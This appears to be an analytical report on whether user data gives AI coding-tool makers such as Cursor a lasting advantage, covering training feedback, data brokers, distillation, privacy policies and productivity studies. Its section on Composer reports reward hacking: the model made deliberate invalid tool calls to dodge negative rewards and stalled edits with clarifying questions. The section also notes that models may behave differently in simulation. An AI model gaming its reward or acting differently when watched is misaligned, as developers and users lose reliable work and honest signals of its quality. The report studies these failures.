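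Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. In that time, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests. Tencent's CodeBuddy, with about 2.7 million requests a day, would need 9 to 12 days to handle as many. Cursor hasn't published the minimum number of requests for a useful update, so a small toolmaker might need far fewer. But Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's feedback is noisy and that progress requires large batches, which favours toolmakers with many users.

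This kind of feedback gives a toolmaker an advantage only while it keeps its users. Last year's acceptance records show how users reacted to a model that is now obsolete, so a newcomer that attracted enough users wouldn't need to match the leader's years of old feedback. In Hagiu and Wright's economic model, a head start is worth little if the newcomer can soon learn as much as the leader.

Slightly old data still works for training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks AI supplied infrastructure for training Composer 2, explains that the model's parameters could change while it was still working on a simulated task. The resulting data was out of date by minutes rather than months. He puts the loss at perhaps a few percent, and says that keeping all the processors busy more than made up for it.

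Other training methods can use much older records. The code a programmer finally wrote is a good example of what they wanted, whichever model made the original suggestion. Tencent's team trained on this kind of code. Records of whole sessions can also go into a new model's main training run, where the model learns to predict text and gets no reward for its own actions.

Cursor has done this on a very large scale with Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and programmers' work with agents. Google's dataset of internal records, by comparison, has about a trillion tokens.

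A large archive may still be valuable even though old acceptance records are a poor basis for reinforcement learning. It's unclear how valuable, because Cursor hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the archive. Grok 4.5 was also trained on research papers, science problems, and difficult tasks in simulated environments.

### How Composer gamed its reward

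A model can learn to earn rewards without doing what its developers want, a problem called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues found two cases in Composer's training on real users.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

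In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. A bad edit could reduce the reward but a question couldn't, so Composer started putting off risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

The simplified reward for Tab also gives zero for showing nothing and a negative score for a poor suggestion. This suits autocomplete, because programmers can keep typing when no suggestion appears, but doing nothing is often the worst outcome for an agent asked to fix a bug.

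Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps Cursor find a fault in its reward. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

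Users only complain about faults they notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a security hole might not be found for months. Until then, the edit that caused it would count as a success because it stayed in the codebase. A toolmaker with more users would collect more of these misleading successes too, so extra data wouldn't correct the error.

Part of what Cursor gained from these episodes was knowledge of how to design rewards. That knowledge can stay useful longer than any particular batch of data, but it is easy to copy because competitors can now read about both faults, even if they have no users of their own.

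### GitHub's evidence from employees

GitHub says that data from Microsoft employees raised Copilot's acceptance rates, but it doesn't say by how much, in which programming languages, or whether the increase was among employees or customers. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* repeats the claim, also without figures.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a newer version of the company's completion model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters. The same update cut latency by 35% and tripled the speed at which the model produces text. Faster suggestions are more likely to appear before the programmer has typed the code by hand, so we can't tell from these figures how much any particular data contributed.

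Better evidence comes from Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the change a programmer will make next. After an earlier approach fell short, GitHub recorded the editing sessions of internal volunteers. Fine-tuning on these recordings produced the first model to beat the untuned ones. A smaller set of carefully selected edits worked better than a larger, less selective one. GitHub later added reinforcement learning, because examples of good edits don't teach a model which edits to avoid.

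These results support the claim that records of real work improve coding tools. They are weaker evidence that the toolmaker with the most users will stay ahead, because the recordings came from volunteers inside the company and quality mattered more than quantity.

### How good Composer 2 and 2.5 are

Cursor built both models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table shows Cursor's results for Composer 2. The scores in brackets are the ones Moonshot and OpenAI reported for their own models.

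| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses public bug reports in several programming languages, it scored 8.6 points higher when both models ran in Cursor's software, but only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot's own score for Kimi. Cursor's training therefore helped most on tasks like Cursor's own, in the software the model had trained in.

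Composer 2.5 came close to the best models of its time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from three coding benchmarks. That put it third, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, when each model ran in its own developer's tool. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cassano says Composer can be smaller, and therefore cheaper, because it only has to do software engineering in Cursor.

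### Why usage data can't take all the credit

Cassano credits Composer 2's performance to a strong base model, extensive further training on code, and reinforcement learning on very many tasks. That reinforcement learning took place in simulated sessions. Cursor added live training on user feedback, and the only gains it has reported from this live training for Composer are the three figures for version 1.5.

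The further training on code may have included customers' data. Sonya Huang of Sequoia suggested to Cassano that Cursor's position gives it access to nearly enough coding data for pretraining, and Cassano agreed. But he described the material as code libraries, common patterns and web data. Cursor hasn't disclosed how much of it came from users.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base model as Composer 2 but changed its training methods. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. For one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Making these tasks requires well-tested code but no usage data. The score on CursorBench rose from 61.3 to 63.2, though Cursor revises the benchmark regularly, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Even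 if they are, the extra artificial tasks could account for the whole gain.

Users' behaviour probably helped Cursor less directly, by showing it which tasks to train its model on. Cursor chose training tasks to match the most common uses of its product. The median request in CursorBench is 390 characters long, while the medians in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined range from 1,185 to 3,055. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two SWE-bench tests. A developer that trained only on tasks like the public ones would prepare its model for the wrong kind of work. Still, a toolmaker could learn this from a few thousand sessions, and Cursor could learn it without any customers, because it took the CursorBench tasks from its own engineers' work.

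Computing power also limited Cursor. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of graphics processors, while the big AI companies had millions. When SpaceX bought it, Cursor said access to more computing power would help it build stronger models.

The later models had that computing power and Cursor's data, but competitors still beat them on some important tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI claimed Grok 4.5 beat some models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not their largest and latest ones. The newer Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. If Cursor's usage data gave it a large advantage, that advantage should be easiest to see on its own benchmark. However, Anthropic also has usage data from a popular coding tool, so this comparison doesn't show how Cursor would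 fare against a company without such data.

### Feedback on longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less. They think feedback will then become less frequent "but also crisper", because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a toolmaker would need about 33,000 judgements of individual steps per agent to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.79%. Those error rates lead to success rates of about 60% and 67% on the whole task, so if users judged whole tasks instead, about 800 judgements per agent would be enough. A toolmaker with 1,000 users who each finish two such tasks a day could make this comparison in a day. Longer tasks could therefore make it easier for a small toolmaker to find out which version of its agent is better.

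It is harder to learn how to improve the model from a single judgement. Composer's sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added more specific feedback. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the model's predictions changed. It then trained the model to make similar predictions without the reminder. Software can detect a call to a missing tool without help from users, so a large user base gives no advantage in correcting mistakes of this kind.

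Longer tasks also slow the feedback. If a user checks an agent's work the next morning, that judgement comes too late for a five-hour update cycle. Cursor would have to update less often or train on reactions to older versions. Users may also check a change to 40 files less carefully than a change to one function, which would make their judgements less reliable.

Each judgement of a long task is probably more useful for comparing versions than a judgement of a short one, but it may be less useful for teaching the model what to do differently unless the user explains what went wrong.

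### A test for compounding gains

Usage data would give a leader a growing advantage if the gains from feedback increased with the number of users while the base model stayed the same. Cursor could test this by training copies of one base model with feedback from none, 1%, 10% or nearly all of its users. It would add simulated tasks so that every copy trained with the same amount of computing power. It would then compare the copies among users whose feedback it had left out of all the training.

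The gains in this table are invented. Each is the increase in edits that stay in the codebase, compared with the copy that had no user feedback.

| Users supplying feedback | Gains level off early | Each tenfold increase adds the same | Gains are proportional to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Nearly all | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A competitor with a hundredth of Cursor's users would get nine-tenths of the benefit in the first case, a third in the second, and almost nothing in the third. Cursor's published results correspond to the bottom row, which is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which case is closest to the truth.

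The test wouldn't need an unusual number of users. If 80% of edits normally stay in the codebase, about 7,300 independent edits per copy would be enough to detect a 2.28% increase. Detecting smaller differences would take more edits, but Cursor should easily have enough traffic. The test would also have to run for several months to show whether the gain keeps growing, because competitors would have time to catch up if it stopped growing after the first week.

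## Whether competitors can get equivalent data

A toolmaker without Cursor's users or Google's records can buy private code, record its own employees, turn public code into practice tasks, or build on models that other companies have trained. Because the leaders can do all of this too, a newcomer catches up only if the extra data helps the newcomer more than it helps the leaders, which is likely if returns to data diminish.

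### Buying private code

SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork for startups that shut down, also sells their records, including source code, emails, documents and Slack messages, to AI developers. It arranged nearly 100 such sales in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Forbes figures cited by TechSpot. One seller, the transcription company cielo24, received more, getting "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of records, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, an extract from the Forbes report.

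These collections are small. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* reports about 100 participating companies, more than 50 million lines of code and more than 3 billion tokens analysed. That averages half a million lines per company, and together the companies have less than twice as much code as Jane Street. If the sales covered all of it, buyers paid between $1 million and $10 million. Matching the trillion tokens in Google's internal dataset at the same rate would take about 33,000 closed startups and cost between $330 million and $3.3 billion. A few AI developers could afford that, but they probably couldn't find enough suitable startups.

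Other brokers publish their prices. HUD AI licenses private codebases to AI developers, and AI Nexus Daily republished an employee's post about it as *Would you license your old/dead codebase as AI training data for $10k?* (2026). Turing, which supplies training data, announced in *AGI Advance* (2025) that it had begun collecting the records of defunct startups under the name Project Lazarus. Three months later, *AGI Advance* (2026) invited founders and engineering leaders in general to share their code.

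| Broker | Material | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleClosure | A closed company's code and work records | $10,000–$100,000 per company |
| HUD | A private codebase with several contributors and a long history | Up to $10,000 per licence |
| Turing | An older codebase, in COBOL for example | $10,000 to over $100,000 |
| Turing | A modern codebase | $1,000 per pull request, up to $10,000 |
| Turing | Tickets, specifications and support threads sold with a codebase | $50 each |

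The higher prices for COBOL support the view that rare material is worth more. Buyers probably turn each pull request into a task that a model can attempt thousands of times. They can't be after large amounts of text, because at Turing's price of $1,000 per pull request, the 12.1 million public pull requests that NVIDIA collected would cost $12.1 billion.

HUD's licences aren't exclusive, so the owner of a codebase can sell it to several AI developers. Jones and Tonetti call data nonrival because many firms can use the same data at once, and these licences are an example. If any developer can buy a codebase, it can help a newcomer catch up but won't give a buyer a lasting lead.

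It is harder to judge how good a substitute this code is. SimpleClosure's *Turn your startup assets into capital* describes the logic in it as "impossible to replicate synthetically" but gives no test results. Most of the sellers are young companies that failed. Their code may be typical of what other startups write, but it can't show how programmers keep a payment system running for twenty years.

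Companies that are still operating have more to lose by selling. Mercor, which pays specialists to help train models, has instead offered workers money for materials from previous jobs, according to Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The examples come from visual effects, but the same approach would work for code if it were legal.

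Mercor's accounts show that the companies already leading in AI benefit most from the wider market for training data. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in half a year, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

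### Privacy and ownership

TechSpot reports that Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that workplace messages are about "identifiable people". His organisation has asked the US Senate Commerce Committee to press for more Federal Trade Commission oversight. SimpleClosure replies that it removes personal information and credentials before a sale. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, told Forbes that parts of the sales platform were still in beta because this removal process had to be "rock solid".

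Deleting names may not hide who wrote a message. If a startup had only one database engineer, everyone who worked there could tell who wrote the messages about the database. Removing more context would protect the engineer better but would also remove some of what the buyer is paying for. Source code has less of this problem, although its change history normally contains programmers' names and email addresses.

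Customers' records raise a separate legal question. SpaceX has discussed buying such records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). In Europe, going out of business doesn't give a company the right to sell data it had no right to sell before.

Ownership is a bigger obstacle for Mercor than for SimpleClosure. A company that shuts down can usually license the code its employees wrote, but a former employee usually can't, because the employer owns the work and often has a confidentiality agreement as well. Mercor replies that it "does not buy intellectual property", but Gizmodo notes that Mercor's messages to workers included the words "looking to purchase".

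HUD's post raises the possibility of letting owners revoke a licence at any time. Revoking it would stop future use but wouldn't remove the code from a model already trained on it.

### Recording employees at work

A large software company can collect data from its own staff without buying it. Holmes and Mann report in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* that Microsoft's leaders see its roughly 100,000 software engineers as an advantage over Anthropic and Cursor. The leaders think Microsoft can develop coding models from the proprietary code these engineers have written and are still writing. GitHub, which already trains on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, has said it will add data from its own employees.

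In April 2026 Meta told US staff that it would record their clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements, along with occasional images of their screens. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that they couldn't opt out on work laptops, and that privacy and labour protections kept the programme out of Europe. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, and later suspended the programme when an engineer discovered that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

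The programme might not have improved Meta's coding tools much even if it had gone smoothly. According to the internal announcement, AI models were already good at coding but needed improvement with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

Elon Musk told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that Grok would train on internal company data, including their contributions, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. But a company gets usage data from its own programmers only if they use its tool, and they may not if rival tools work better. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for this reason, and that some staff in the company's AI division were coding with Claude.

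Small firms can do some of this too. Google's team improved its editing tool with 400 volunteer rewrites, which 50 programmers could supply by writing eight each. Matching the 50,000 examples in Tencent's main training set would take the same 50 people 100 working days at ten examples a day, which is tedious but possible, especially if software collects the examples automatically. But a small staff can't match the variety of thousands of customers' work, and employees may tolerate faults that would drive a customer away.

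### Making practice tasks from public code

Developers can also manufacture training material. A common way to build a simulated task environment from a public project goes like this:

1. Copy the project as it stood on some date, and install everything it needs to run.
2. Run its tests and note which ones pass.
3. Plant a bug, remove a feature or undo a past fix, so that some of those tests fail.
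4. Have a language model describe the problem as a user might.
5. Let the agent attempt a repair, and score it on whether the tests pass again.

In 2025 the academic project SWE-smith made about 50,000 coding tasks from 128 public repositories, an average of nearly 400 each. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters was trained on recordings of a stronger model attempting some of these tasks, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA's smaller model, which got most of its mid-training gain from agent recordings, reached 64.5% on the same test in 2026.

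The price is low compared with private code. Shen and colleagues spent $1,300 per project on recorded sessions. At that rate, covering 1,000 public projects would cost $1.3 million, near the bottom of the range for SimpleClosure's hundred or so sales. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must attempt every task many times. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated environments, according to TechSpot. At that scale, a company short of human data needs money and computing power instead.

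Public code is a good substitute for private data when tests can check whether the work is right. It is less useful for vague requests, or for choosing between two designs that both pass. An AI developer could make tasks built from public code more like real requests by writing shorter prompts and asking for bigger changes, but would still have to guess what programmers wanted.

Purchased records could help close this gap. SimpleClosure's customers include companies that build simulated environments, and one such company, micro1, sells a mock holding company where agents practise office work. Its head, Ali Ansari, told Forbes that "the noise in the real-world environments is required to accurately test models". The claim is plausible for tasks in which an agent must work out which of several contradictory documents is current, though Ansari has a commercial interest in making it.

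### Starting from other companies' models

A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Composer, avoids most of the cost of pretraining. It also gets whatever capabilities the model gained from the original developer's own data, without access to that data.

The best open-weight models still trail in coding. According to the models' developers, Beam 1.0 fails more than three times as many of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks as Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of 24 points. That equals a little over three months of progress at the benchmark's recent pace, but the real lag is probably longer because the last points on a test tend to be the hardest to gain.

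A newcomer can narrow the gap by training on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. The newcomer gives the stronger model a set of tasks, records its searches, edits and commands, discards the bad attempts, and trains its own model on the rest. Its model can then learn skills from the stronger model without the data that produced them. Suppose Claude learned from Anthropic's users not to make unrelated edits. Claude's sessions would contain thousands of examples of restrained editing, and a model trained on them could pick up the habit even if it had no users of its own.

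A student model trained to imitate a teacher model learns from what the teacher did but not from how users reacted, so it can copy good behavior without learning what to change next. It also copies the teacher's mistakes, unless tests or reviewers catch them. The small model that Shen and colleagues trained on Django sessions roughly matched its teacher on Django but didn't clearly beat it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A toolmaker that follows these terms can still train on the outputs of open-weight models whose licences allow it, as Shen and colleagues did with GLM-4.5-Air, but open-weight models are some months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

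Terms of use are difficult to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot makes Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2. If the accusation is right and Moonshot trained its released models on the exchanges, other toolmakers could benefit from Claude's abilities without breaking Anthropic's terms themselves. Blocking accounts can slow this, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

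A newcomer can also pay to use a leading model and build a product on it, which the same terms generally allow. This gives the newcomer the leader's coding ability immediately, but the supplier can change the price or stop selling access. When SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor, Platformer asked whether Anthropic would cut off Cursor's access to Claude, because the deal would put one of Anthropic's largest customers under a competitor's control.

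### Who may train on customers' work

GitHub stores an enormous amount of private code but has agreed not to train on most of it. The policy it adopted in April 2026 excludes business plans, enterprise-owned repositories, and private repositories "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers. If an individual subscriber uses Copilot inside a private repository, GitHub may still use the snippets Copilot processes for training unless the subscriber has opted out. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft and other affiliates, but not with outside model developers for their own training.

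Other toolmakers make a similar distinction between individuals and organisations. Anthropic trains on individual users' chats and coding sessions unless they opt out, according to Feedbagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*. The table gives the default rules. The rules for Cursor predate its sale to SpaceX.

| Toolmaker | Individual plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Trains unless the user opts out | Doesn't train |
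| Anthropic | Trains unless the user opts out | Doesn't train unless the customer agrees |
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Doesn't train unless the customer agrees |
| Cursor | Trains unless the user turns on privacy mode | Administrators can turn on privacy mode for everyone |

Employers also try to keep their code out of individual plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval.

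Some companies object even to having their data stored. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, including data from customers whose agreements had promised no retention. Microsoft responded by limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Microsoft sells a competing tool, so it has more reason than most companies to be careful with Anthropic.

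Toolmakers that collect too much data can lose the data they already have. In July 2026, a researcher found that Grok Build, then SpaceXAI's own coding assistant, was uploading entire repositories. In one test, it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded until then. Cursor's staff later investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

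The most valuable corporate code is therefore largely closed to both toolmakers and their competitors. Google and Microsoft can train on their own code, but they can't freely train on a bank's code. This weakens the data feedback loop for toolmakers that sell mainly to businesses, because each new customer brings revenue but little training data.

Suppose a leading toolmaker has a million users, 80% of them on business plans, and a newcomer has 200,000 users, 20% of them on business plans. If neither company trains on business users' data and half of each company's individual subscribers opt out, the leader can train on data from 100,000 people and the newcomer on data from 80,000. In this invented example, a fivefold lead in users shrinks to a 25% lead in usable data. A toolmaker might therefore sell individual plans at a loss to get more training data.

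### What has no close substitute

Users' reactions to the current version of a tool are the hardest data for a competitor to replace. Archives from startups that have shut down don't contain them, and a model distilled from a stronger one learns only from what the stronger model did. The competitor's own employees can supply some of these reactions, and simulated tasks can stand in for them where tests can score the result. For the rest, the competitor needs its own customers or enough money to buy a company that has them.

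SpaceX took the second route. Its agreement gave it the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Platformer, listed Cursor's data, product and distribution among the attractions. We therefore can't infer from the price what the data alone was worth. If the gains from feedback level off early, a newcomer that can attract even a modest number of individual users may need to spend far less.

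Long records from large organisations are also scarce. Public projects include reviews and bug fixes, and records from closed startups can add private messages and design documents. Neither source is likely to include decades of build failures, production traces and repairs from one enormous system. Google has such records, and a few other companies probably have similar ones, but they have little reason to sell them to competitors.

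A toolmaker that wants similar records could try to license them from banks or insurers, which don't compete with it. Nothing fully replaces a company's own code and history for work inside that company, though its competitors don't need them.

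## Whether AI coding tools help novices or experts more

A new firm that rents a leading model still needs people who can use it well. If coding tools help novices most, a firm with few senior programmers can build software it couldn't build before. If they help experts most, firms that already employ experts will benefit more, even when everyone rents the same tool. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they define expertise differently.

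### Four kinds of expertise

| Kind of expertise | Example at an insurance company | Firms that benefit if it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | A new hire who has written software for 15 years | Those that can attract senior programmers |
| Knowledge of the codebase | An engineer who has maintained the claims system for a decade | Established firms with long-serving staff |
| Knowledge of the subject | An actuary who knows how to calculate reserves | Those with specialists in their field, even if they have few programmers |
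| Practice with the tool | Someone who has used a coding agent every day for months | Early adopters, until others catch up |

Different kinds of expertise don't always go together. An actuary may never have written code, and a new hire may know nothing about an insurer's claims system. Most studies record one or two kinds of expertise and let the others vary.

Doing well with a tool is also different from gaining a lot from it. Suppose an expert completes 80% of a set of tasks alone and 90% with a coding tool, while a novice completes 5% alone and 50% with the tool. The expert does better with the tool, but the novice gains 45 percentage points and the expert only 10. To measure the gain, a study must compare work done with and without the tool, and some of the studies below don't.

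### Autocomplete tools

In an early experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time, and less experienced programmers gained more. But the task involved no existing codebase, so programmers couldn't benefit from already knowing one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) adds that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

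*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen programmers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it was still an autocomplete tool. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each of 4,867 programmers completed per week.

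Many people with access never used Copilot, so the researchers compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on users. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, access raised output by 3.9%, which works out at about 22% for users. The researchers' preferred estimate for all three companies is 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

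Only Microsoft supplied data on job level and length of service. Cui and colleagues split its programmers at the median of each.

| Group at Microsoft | Pull requests | Commits (saved changes) | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior | +7% | +16% | +13% |
| Shorter service | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer service | +13% | +8% | +9% |

The less experienced group gained more on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If Copilot helped juniors and seniors equally, chance would produce a gap in pull requests at least this large about one time in eight. The gap in commits is almost zero. Programmers with longer tenure were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which would lower their estimated gain even if it helped them just as much while they used it.

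The table can't separate years of programming from knowledge of the codebase, because someone who has been at Microsoft for ten years usually has more of both. The median length of service was between two and four years, so many people in the "shorter service" group may have had long careers elsewhere.

Open-source programmers show the opposite pattern. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026), a study in *Science* found that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. It found that the entire gain came from experienced programmers, even though less experienced ones used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27%).

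Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a preprint of that study, *Who is using AI to code?* They had one language model describe human-written functions in English and another write new code from the descriptions. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart and ran it on millions of Python functions from GitHub. They then compared each programmer's commits between periods of heavier and lighter AI use.

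Nobody assigned these programmers to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, someone who starts a new project might both write more code and try new tools. The preprint measures experience by years on GitHub, which would make an experienced programmer who joined last year look like a beginner. The classifier's mistakes tend to make AI's effect look smaller than it is. If the classifier makes more mistakes on beginners' code, it would hide more of their gain.

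The Microsoft and GitHub results could both be right. Microsoft's junior programmers are professionals who passed its hiring process and have colleagues to review their work, while a beginner on GitHub may be teaching themselves. Copilot might save time for people who can recognise a good suggestion but would be slow to write it, and do little for people who can't yet judge its suggestions.

### METR's two trials

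Using coding agents takes different skills from using autocomplete. In a small experiment with both, *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with agents and 25% with an autocomplete-style assistant. Findings from 2023 may therefore reveal little about who benefits from agents.

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own working times.

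AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. This mistake is a reason to doubt surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

The trial is often taken as evidence that AI slows experts down. It had no novices for comparison, however, and its participants were experts in a particular sense. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. The trial can still show whether AI helped more on the tasks these people knew least about. Becker and colleagues estimated this with an equation of the form

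log(time) = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × familiar + β₃ × (AI × familiar) + δ × log(forecast)

"AI" is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, "familiar" is 1 for tasks the programmer knew well, and "forecast" is the expected time without AI. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β₁ − 1 on unfamiliar tasks and e^(β₁ + β₃) − 1 on familiar ones. For example, if β₁ were −0.1 and β₃ were 0.3, AI would cut the time by about 10% on unfamiliar tasks and increase it by 22% on familiar ones.

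The actual estimates also showed a bigger slowdown on familiar tasks, but Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. The programmers' comments fit the pattern. One was using a feature called Git hooks for the first time and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another knew an odd-looking line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but the model had no access to that information.

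A separate study observed 19 programmers working with Cursor and found that the main barrier was the agent's lack of this kind of unwritten knowledge, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Someone who knows the codebase can supply what the agent lacks, but may also need the agent less. Becker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on the project might turn the slowdown into a speedup. They didn't test this, so it's unclear whether training on private code would mainly help newcomers, who lack the unwritten knowledge, or long-serving staff, who otherwise have to explain it.

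The trial found no clear benefit from practice with Cursor over the first 50 hours. Only one participant had practiced longer, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that this person worked 38% faster with AI. One person is too few to show whether practice caused the speedup.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR (2026) calls these results unreliable and says AI probably helps more than they suggest.

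The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

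Holding tasks back from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If she holds back those three, the trial records a saving of 5%, although the true average is 21.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates a 6% speedup in the recorded data. A rough adjustment for missing tasks and people, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, raises the estimate to 20%.

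The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that they avoided submitting especially important or daunting tasks, in case they had to do them without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate, even for the tools of early 2025.

This selection could also distort the comparison between novices and experts in a trial that included both. Novices probably have more tasks they wouldn't attempt without AI, so withholding those tasks from the trial would hide more of their gain.

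### Agents inside companies

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that used Cursor's agent by default with eight similar ones that didn't. The first group merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in the share of changes that programmers soon reversed, according to LeadDev, a trade publication. The comparison group was small, so some of the difference could have other causes, such as faster growth at the companies that used the agent.

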